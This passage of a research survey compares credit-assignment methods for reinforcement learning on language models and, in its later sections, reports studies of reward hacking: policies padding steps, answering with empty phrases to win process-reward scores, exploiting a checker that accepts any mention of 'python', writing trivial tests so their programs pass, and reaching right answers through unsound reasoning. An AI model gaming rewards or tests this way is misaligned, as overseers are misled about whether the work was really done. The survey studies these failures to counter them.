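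Coverage is a more serious problem for language models because their state is the whole text so far. Two different beginnings never lead to the same state, so the argument about canceling errors no longer helps. If the state in the left-or-right task included all earlier choices, $C$ would rise from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, with tokens as actions, their coverage measure essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts. The theorem still holds, but its bound may be too large to be useful. The theorem also assumes a fixed data set, while GRPO samples new solutions during training.

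The theorem also compares something different from the methods described so far. When a program checks only the final answer, the true reward of every earlier step is zero, so seeing those rewards would tell the learner nothing. Finer credit instead relies on estimates such as advantages, which are the subject of a second theorem. Take any policy μ and reward each step with its advantage under μ. The expected total that another policy π then collects is

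$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h} A^\mu(s_h, a_h)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected outcome reward. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on π, the policy that collects the most advantage also has the best outcomes.

Rewarding each step with the value after it can give a failed solution more reward than a correct one. The failed four-step solution would collect 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.50, while a solution that reached the right answer in a single step would collect 1. Rewarding steps with their advantages instead gives totals of −0.50 and +0.50. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which the best policy under value rewards falls at least 1/3 short of the true optimum. They count Math-Shepherd among the methods that use such rewards, although training with it did raise accuracy. The theorem about advantages covers only which policy is best, not how many samples training needs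 to find it.

### The same compute spent on more attempts

GRPO's coarse credit leaves much room for improvement. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the steps in solutions to 500 MATH problems without knowing whether each solution succeeded. It judged 51.5% of the steps in failed solutions to be correct in themselves, and 6.6% of the steps in successful solutions to be wrong. Not all of the correct steps deserve a reward, since they can include calculations that follow properly from an earlier mistake, like step 4 of the running example.

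Sampling more ordinary solutions is nevertheless hard to beat, as a rough calculation shows. After step 2 of the example, the final reward has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. VinePPO's estimate of the step's advantage, with nine continuations from each boundary, has a variance of about 0.05, or about a quarter of that. But the continuations for all four steps take 22.5 times as many tokens as the solution itself. Using those tokens to sample additional solutions would reduce the variance of the average gradient by a factor of 23.5.

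Token counts only partly measure the compute and time that training takes. The continuations need no gradient calculation, and larger batches eventually stop speeding up training. VinePPO saved time compared with PPO.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test with agents, models that act in an environment over many turns. Its method, PROVER, has a separate language model compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and select up to four consecutive turns that may explain why a successful attempt succeeded. The policy then continues eight times from just before those turns and eight times from just after them. If the success rate is higher from the later point, PROVER adds the increase to GRPO's advantage for those turns. It does this only when some, but fewer than half,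 of the attempts succeed.

The control gave GRPO as many additional attempts as PROVER used for its continuations. These are the average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, where an agent answers questions by searching a collection of texts:

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with additional attempts | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| SPO, successive segments | 50.5% | 60.6% |
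| SPO, tree | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| CriticSearch | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The additional attempts did not help GRPO on average, while PROVER gained 5.4 and 4.3 points. Resampling alone was not enough, since both versions of SPO did worse than GRPO with the smaller model and only slightly better with the larger one. CriticSearch assigns credit directly from a language model's judgments of individual actions, without testing them through continuations.

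The choice of turns mattered most. When Jung and colleagues picked turns at random and kept the rest of the method, the larger model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. On SearchQA, continuations showed an improvement for 19.5% of the random segments and 62.5% of those the judge chose. A judge with 9 billion parameters also beat random selection in all three environments, so the judge did not have to be especially strong.

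The control probably gave GRPO few additional attempts, since PROVER generated only 2 to 17% more tokens than GRPO with the 4-billion-parameter policy. The result shows that a little extra sampling can help more in a well-chosen comparison than in ordinary training, but not how GRPO would perform with several times the compute. Matching the number of attempts also doesn't account for the judge, which cost 4 to 11 cents per training step, or the time needed to restore environments. PROVER's training steps took 10% longer than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA.

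Jung and colleagues report how much scores vary between repeated evaluations, but not between repeated training runs. The smaller model scored 3.5 points lower on WebShop with additional attempts than without them. More data should not normally lower scores, so scores may vary by several points between training runs by chance.

Gains were smaller in the closest comparisons in mathematics, where the tree methods and DeepSearch led ordinary training by less than two points with roughly equal compute. Double-rollout training had a larger lead over GRPO, even though GRPO sampled many more solutions, but it gives every step in a solution the same credit. These results show that using samples better can help more than drawing more of them, but they are weaker evidence for assigning credit within a solution.

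### When the model never succeeds

Much of an ordinary training budget goes to problems that provide no signal. In a GRPO run on MATH with eight solutions per problem, Yu and colleagues found that all eight had the same reward in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

Sampling more solutions per problem can help when the model succeeds only some of the time. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, all the solutions in a group of eight are right 43% of the time, compared with 19% for a group of sixteen. But if the model never solves a problem, sampling more solutions doesn't help, and neither does any method that derives its credit from successes.

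*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied this case with a search puzzle. The model sees a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must find the path from the center to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the hard version, in which the center has ten branches of ten nodes each.

They tried four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, with one advantage per solution.
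- VinePPO, with three continuations per boundary and, in a further trial, more.
- Progress rewards, which add each step's advantage under a different policy, called the prover, to the outcome advantage.
- Best-of-N training, which encourages the model to get at least one of several attempts right.

VinePPO and progress rewards made each iteration about five times slower, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained with them for about five times longer. The success rate still stayed at zero with all four methods.

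Every continuation failed, so every advantage was zero and VinePPO provided no learning signal. Progress rewards can avoid this if the prover sometimes succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles, which produced nonzero step advantages about 50% and 60% of the time. The policy still solved nothing, and its output often degenerated into repeated words or characters. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the policy. The second theorem of Jia and colleagues allows any policy to serve as the prover, but this experiment shows that training can fail to reach the optimum even when the reward has the right one.

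When half of the training problems were easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard ones too. The prover with 65% accuracy had trained only on these easier puzzles, using ordinary outcome rewards, so they had already produced a result that finer credit could not.

Easier problems helped only if they taught something that carried over to the hard puzzles. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list. Neither mixture helped with the hard puzzles. A mixture of all four kinds did, so a developer may not need to know in advance which difficulty is right.

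All four methods worked on a version with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, but each took about five times as long, so it didn't save time overall.

These experiments used one small model and one artificial task, and they provide little evidence about methods that bring in other information. For hard problems, the source of the signal matters more than how finely a method divides it. A verifier can credit the correct beginning of a failed solution, as in VPPO, and a reference solution can supply intermediate questions, as in SCRL.

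### Turns and tokens in ProCredit

Some environments can supply such a signal with little extra work. In AppWorld, an agent uses several applications to carry out a request, and programmed checks determine whether it succeeded. For a request to move one alarm and disable two others, each of the three changes has its own check. In *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the trainer runs these checks after every turn as well as at the end. Each turn's reward is half the change in the fraction of checks passed.

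ProCredit compares each attempt's total reward, including progress, with the totals of other attempts at the same task. It also compares the reward from each turn onward with the average over all turns for that task. As a result, a turn gets more credit than the next one by exactly the reward for its own progress. The method needs no additional attempts, and it can learn from a group in which every attempt fails if some attempts get further than others. Some did in 54.9% of such groups with a 4-billion-parameter model and 38.6% with a 9-billion-parameter one.

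Ma and colleagues also tested whether smaller units would help. The percentages of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Where progress counts | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (GRPO) | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| The whole attempt | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| The turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| The token | 63.2% | 74.6% | 78.5% |

Assigning credit to turns scored 8.3 points higher than assigning it to tokens on the smallest model and 3.6 points higher on the middle one, and the two were nearly equal on the largest. The gap on the middle model is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points for turns and 4.8 for tokens.

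The token version adds no information about individual tokens. It takes the credit for a turn of $n$ tokens and subtracts $k/n$ of the turn's progress reward at the $k$-th token. The first tokens of a useful turn therefore keep almost all of the reward and the last token loses all of it, even if the last tokens complete the command that changed the alarm. These differences in credit have nothing to do with what the tokens contributed. Similarly, random token weights brought no gain over GRPO in the control by Li and colleagues. SDPO, whose teacher scored each token separately, did benefit from token-level credit. The best unit for assigning credit is therefore the smallest one for which the method provides evidence.

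The discount on later rewards looks like a minor setting, but it had a larger effect than the choice of unit. If ProCredit discounts later rewards by 5% per turn, early turns get less credit in longer attempts, and the model learns to stop sooner. This lowered the completion rate by 3, 10 and 14 points on the three models. GiGPO, a competing method that compares turns starting from the same state, uses such a discount by default. On the largest model, it scored 57.0% with the discount and 74.4% without it. If Ma and colleagues had tested GiGPO only with its default discount, ProCredit's lead would have appeared to be 22 points instead of about 4.

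The benefit also depends on the baseline and the size of the model. ProCredit beat the best outcome-only method by 4.1 points on the smallest model, 1.2 on the middle one and 0.2 on the largest. On a harder test with unfamiliar applications, the leads were 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, so outcome rewards leave less information to recover, and that harder tasks might restore the benefit. In mathematics, by contrast, training on the most uncertain tokens produced larger gains on larger models.

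### What papers report about cost and uncertainty

A fair comparison needs the same model, data and budget, and repeated training to show how much results vary by chance. Zhang checked 42 papers on credit assignment for this information:

| Item | Reported | Partial, indirect or unclear | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with credit for whole attempts | 40 | – | 2 | – |
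| Test of the credit method's own contribution | 39 | – | 3 | – |
| Same model, data and budget | 19 | 21 | – | 2 |
| Added cost in numbers | 21 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Variation across training runs | 10 | 11 | 21 | – |

Nearly all the papers compared their method with a baseline, but fewer than half fully matched the model, data and budget. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents. Many of the gains in mathematics are only one to three points, and a single run can't show whether a difference that small would recur. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and these counts measure how thoroughly the papers report their experiments, not how well their methods work.

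Zhang, whose survey covers work up to the end of July 2026, found no systematic answer to whether a fixed compute budget is better used for more attempts or for finer credit. He conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as attempts get longer. Longer attempts contain more irrelevant steps for a single reward to reinforce or penalize, but the compute needed to resample from every step also rises steeply with length. The conjecture is therefore more plausible for methods that choose a few places to test, as PROVER does, or that read progress directly from the environment.

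To settle the question, researchers would have to train the same model with finer and coarser credit at several budgets, tune both methods equally well and repeat the runs. They would also have to count everything that uses the budget, including judges, teachers and idle hardware.

### Credit in large training runs

In 2026, researchers working on alternatives still treated one advantage per attempt as the norm. Ma and colleagues describe the standard recipe for training agents as using a single outcome reward and comparing it across attempts at the same task. Jung and colleagues call GRPO a widely used foundation for such training.

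DeepSeek followed this pattern with both R1 and DeepSeekMath-V2. The Qwen3 team's on-policy distillation is a partial exception, because it gave each token its own signal. All three examples are from 2025, so they may not reflect what the largest developers do now.

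## How step signals are gamed and what they do to written reasoning

Finer-grained credit gives the policy more scores to raise, and the policy can sometimes raise them without reasoning better. DeepSeek cited this problem, usually called reward hacking, as one reason it did not use process reward models to train R1. How easily reward hacking happens depends on what produces the step scores and how training combines them.

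### Padding and the worst step

The simplest trick is to add easy steps. Suppose a PRM gives three steps the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward for the solution is their sum. Two more easy steps, such as restating the problem, nearly double the reward while the mistake stays in place:

| Solution | Scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Two easy steps added | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
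| Weak step left out | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Averaging the scores only partly helps, because the same padding raises the average from 0.63 to 0.74. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw policies trained with a judge model pad their work by splitting simple operations into many steps that were easy to get right. The policies also squeezed whole solutions into a single step.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the minimum instead. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step, as developers often do when a PRM chooses among finished solutions. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get 0. To fit this into ordinary training code, PURE rescales each score $r_i$ to

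$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and then adds up the results as usual. With the setting $T = 0.1$, the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0999, so the sum is almost exactly the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The PRM scored remarks about how to approach a problem higher than attempts to solve it, so the policy learned to write the remarks and skip the solution. By step 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 48.3%, the same as training on final answers alone. (The paper prints 49.3%, but its five scores average 48.3%.)

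The last row of the table shows the weakness of the minimum, which is that a policy can raise it by leaving out a difficult step, though not by padding. At training step 270, the PRM's rewards were still rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, because the policy had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." or nothing. The PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, so it didn't penalize these replies. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

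Checking the final answers to a tenth of the training problems prevented it and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that five-point gain comes from one benchmark of 40 problems, but the mixed reward also beat the PRM alone by two and three points on two other base models.

### Steps that only look right

A policy can also write steps that only resemble good reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with GRPO, using only PRM scores as rewards. With a PRM from the Skywork family, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

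To test what the PRM was rewarding, another model reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%, depended on wording. The other 57% remained after rewording, but this doesn't show that the mathematics was correct. The model was also very weak for AIME problems, so it had little chance of earning rewards by solving them correctly.

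The second PRM, from the Qwen team, was built to find the first wrong step. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward, as PURE does. Within 100 training steps, the policy was answering every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so the reward was 1.0, but accuracy was 0%.

Both failures occur when a judge credits text that doesn't deserve it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Bruss, Bedi and Huang, 2026) argues that this error is more harmful than rejecting good steps, which mainly slows exploration, because accepting bad steps steers the policy toward them.

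Learned judges don't always fail this way. Rahman and colleagues also trained a policy on their judge's overall verdict. They gave no separate credit for steps and strictly checked the answer's format. The judge wrote an assessment of every step before giving its verdict. The policy averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on known answers.

### What outcome-derived signals inherit

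Hou and colleagues call the signals in TreeRL "inherently resistant to reward hacking" because they come from graded solutions and need no separate reward model. The claim holds for the tricks described so far, since adding fluent restatements or splitting one step into ten leaves a solution's total advantage unchanged. VinePPO's estimates have the same protection.

But the signals are only as good as the program that checks the answers. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, at random. A prefix with the true value $V$ then appears to have the value

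$$a + (1 - a - b)\,V$$

and every advantage shrinks by the factor $1 - a - b$. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.15$, the step that lost the minus sign in the running example gets −0.40 instead of −0.50. The signal is weaker but still points the right way.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that random ones mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on 500 MATH problems when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct.

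Errors that the policy can trigger do far more damage. In an arithmetic experiment from the same review, the checker wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Finer credit does not prevent this. If writing "python" raises the chance of acceptance from 0.25 to 1, resampling gives that step an advantage of +0.75, so training reinforces the step that exploits the checker.

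How often a checker accepts a wrong answer depends on the task. Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely do, and more often reject a right answer because of its format. Tests for programs tend to err by accepting wrong ones. The original tests of one popular programming benchmark accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found only about half of such programs to be wrong.

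A signal derived from outcomes rewards any step that makes the accepted answer more likely, whether or not the step is sound, because even a perfect checker checks only the final answer. Suppose that after losing the minus sign, the model abandons the calculation and writes the right answer from memory. The chance of success rises from 0.25 to 1, so the step gets +0.75, although nothing in the trace supports the answer.

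### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Language models often reach right answers through invalid steps. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to check correct solutions from three models, and it found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of the solutions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions that contained invalid steps stayed near 30%.

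*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports higher rates for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, 50% to 69% of their right answers came with reasoning that scored below the paper's threshold.

Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, 4 with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 with flawed reasoning. Because the questions were chosen to elicit this problem, the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

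The "miracle steps" of the title are jumps to a correct result that the earlier steps don't justify. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model often remembers the answer. When they made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws.

All these figures depend on the judge. Ding and colleagues found that many judge models object to trifles such as an unsimplified fraction, which inflates the count. *EngTrace* (2025) found the reverse in engineering problems, where its automatic checks caught only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

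Training on outcomes still favors sound reasoning to some extent, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this case by counting a solution as correct only if its answer is right and a judge accepts its reasoning. Its theoretical guarantee covers only the training problems. Sound solutions can become more common even if the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays constant. If accuracy doubles from 40% to 80% and that share stays at 30%, sound solutions rise from 28% to 56% of all attempts, and right answers with flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 24%.

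However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies a group of problems where the reasoning behind right answers stayed poor throughout training.

Penalizing flawed solutions from the start isn't ideal either, since a lucky shortcut can be a weak model's first route to the right answer. In Ding and colleagues' trial, treating right answers with flawed reasoning as failures slowed early progress but raised final accuracy. Their method, FAPO, gives right answers a reward of 1 if the reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and gives wrong answers −1. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's mean. If a group of eight has one sound, two flawed and five wrong solutions, the mean is −0.5, so training reinforces the flawed ones. Once five are sound, two flawed and one wrong, the mean is +0.5, so training discourages the flawed ones.

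Mang and colleagues instead scored each solution against a list of criteria for its problem. Compared with training on final answers, this reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50, though harmless slips rose from 67 to 118 as solutions became more detailed. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one fully sound solution for 62.6% of 2024 AIME problems, up from 26.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions. A comparison with human graders found no bias toward the new method, but an independent judge would have made the result more convincing.

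### MONA and approval without hindsight

Besides gaming a reward with a single misleading step or answer, a policy can use one step to make a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), addresses this by not crediting a step for rewards that come later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, while MONA adjusts it to increase only its own reward. Planning then has to come from an overseer, a person or a model, who approves of steps that seem likely to be useful later, without seeing their results.

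In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming task in words. It first wrote test cases, which another model scored for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the task. It then wrote a program, and the reward was based on the share of its own tests that the program passed. Some invented numbers show the temptation:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
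|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favors trivial tests because it compares total rewards. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, which are equal, so it does not favor trivial ones.

Over ten runs of each method, the policy with ordinary training learned to write correct but very simple tests, and programs that passed them without solving the task. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA policy earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The starting model had instructions to program badly, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment shows how the problem can arise but not how often it does in practice.

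MONA's main drawback is that the policy can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which experts first thought was a mistake. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems. MONA also doesn't prevent gaming within one step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected outputs of the tests.

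The restriction on hindsight rules out most automatic ways of assigning credit, because resampling, trees and critics trained on outcomes all use information about later results to score earlier steps. When Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the model again gamed the signal across steps.

### Judging the text or where it leads

The mechanisms differ in how much attention they pay to the reasoning itself:

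| Mechanism | What it judges |
|---|---|
| PRMs trained on correctness labels, written critiques, rubrics, Lean | What the trace says |
| MONA's overseer | What a step says or does, and whether it looks useful |
| Critics, PRMs trained on sampled completions | What the trace says, as a clue to where it leads |
| Teachers that have seen the answer | How probable the wording is, given the answer |
| Checks of intermediate answers | The results stated along the way |
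| GRPO, resampling, trees, search with graded endings | Only where the trace leads |
| Entropy and margin weights | Neither, since they only rescale credit from the outcome |

Training pressure on the content of reasoning can make that reasoning less informative to a reader.

Rewarding only the answers doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 40 kinds of puzzles and other short tasks. To measure the sufficiency of a reasoning trace, they deleted the answer from it and asked another model to work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. If both attempts agreed, the trace was complete enough to stand alone. To measure causal importance, they cut the trace short at each token and measured how much the model's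 probability for its own answer changed.

Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance fell on 19. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the written reasoning contributed little to the answers.

Fine-tuning on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, with no loss of accuracy. But a trace can score well on sufficiency even when it leaves out necessary steps, so a higher score doesn't prove that a reader could check the argument.
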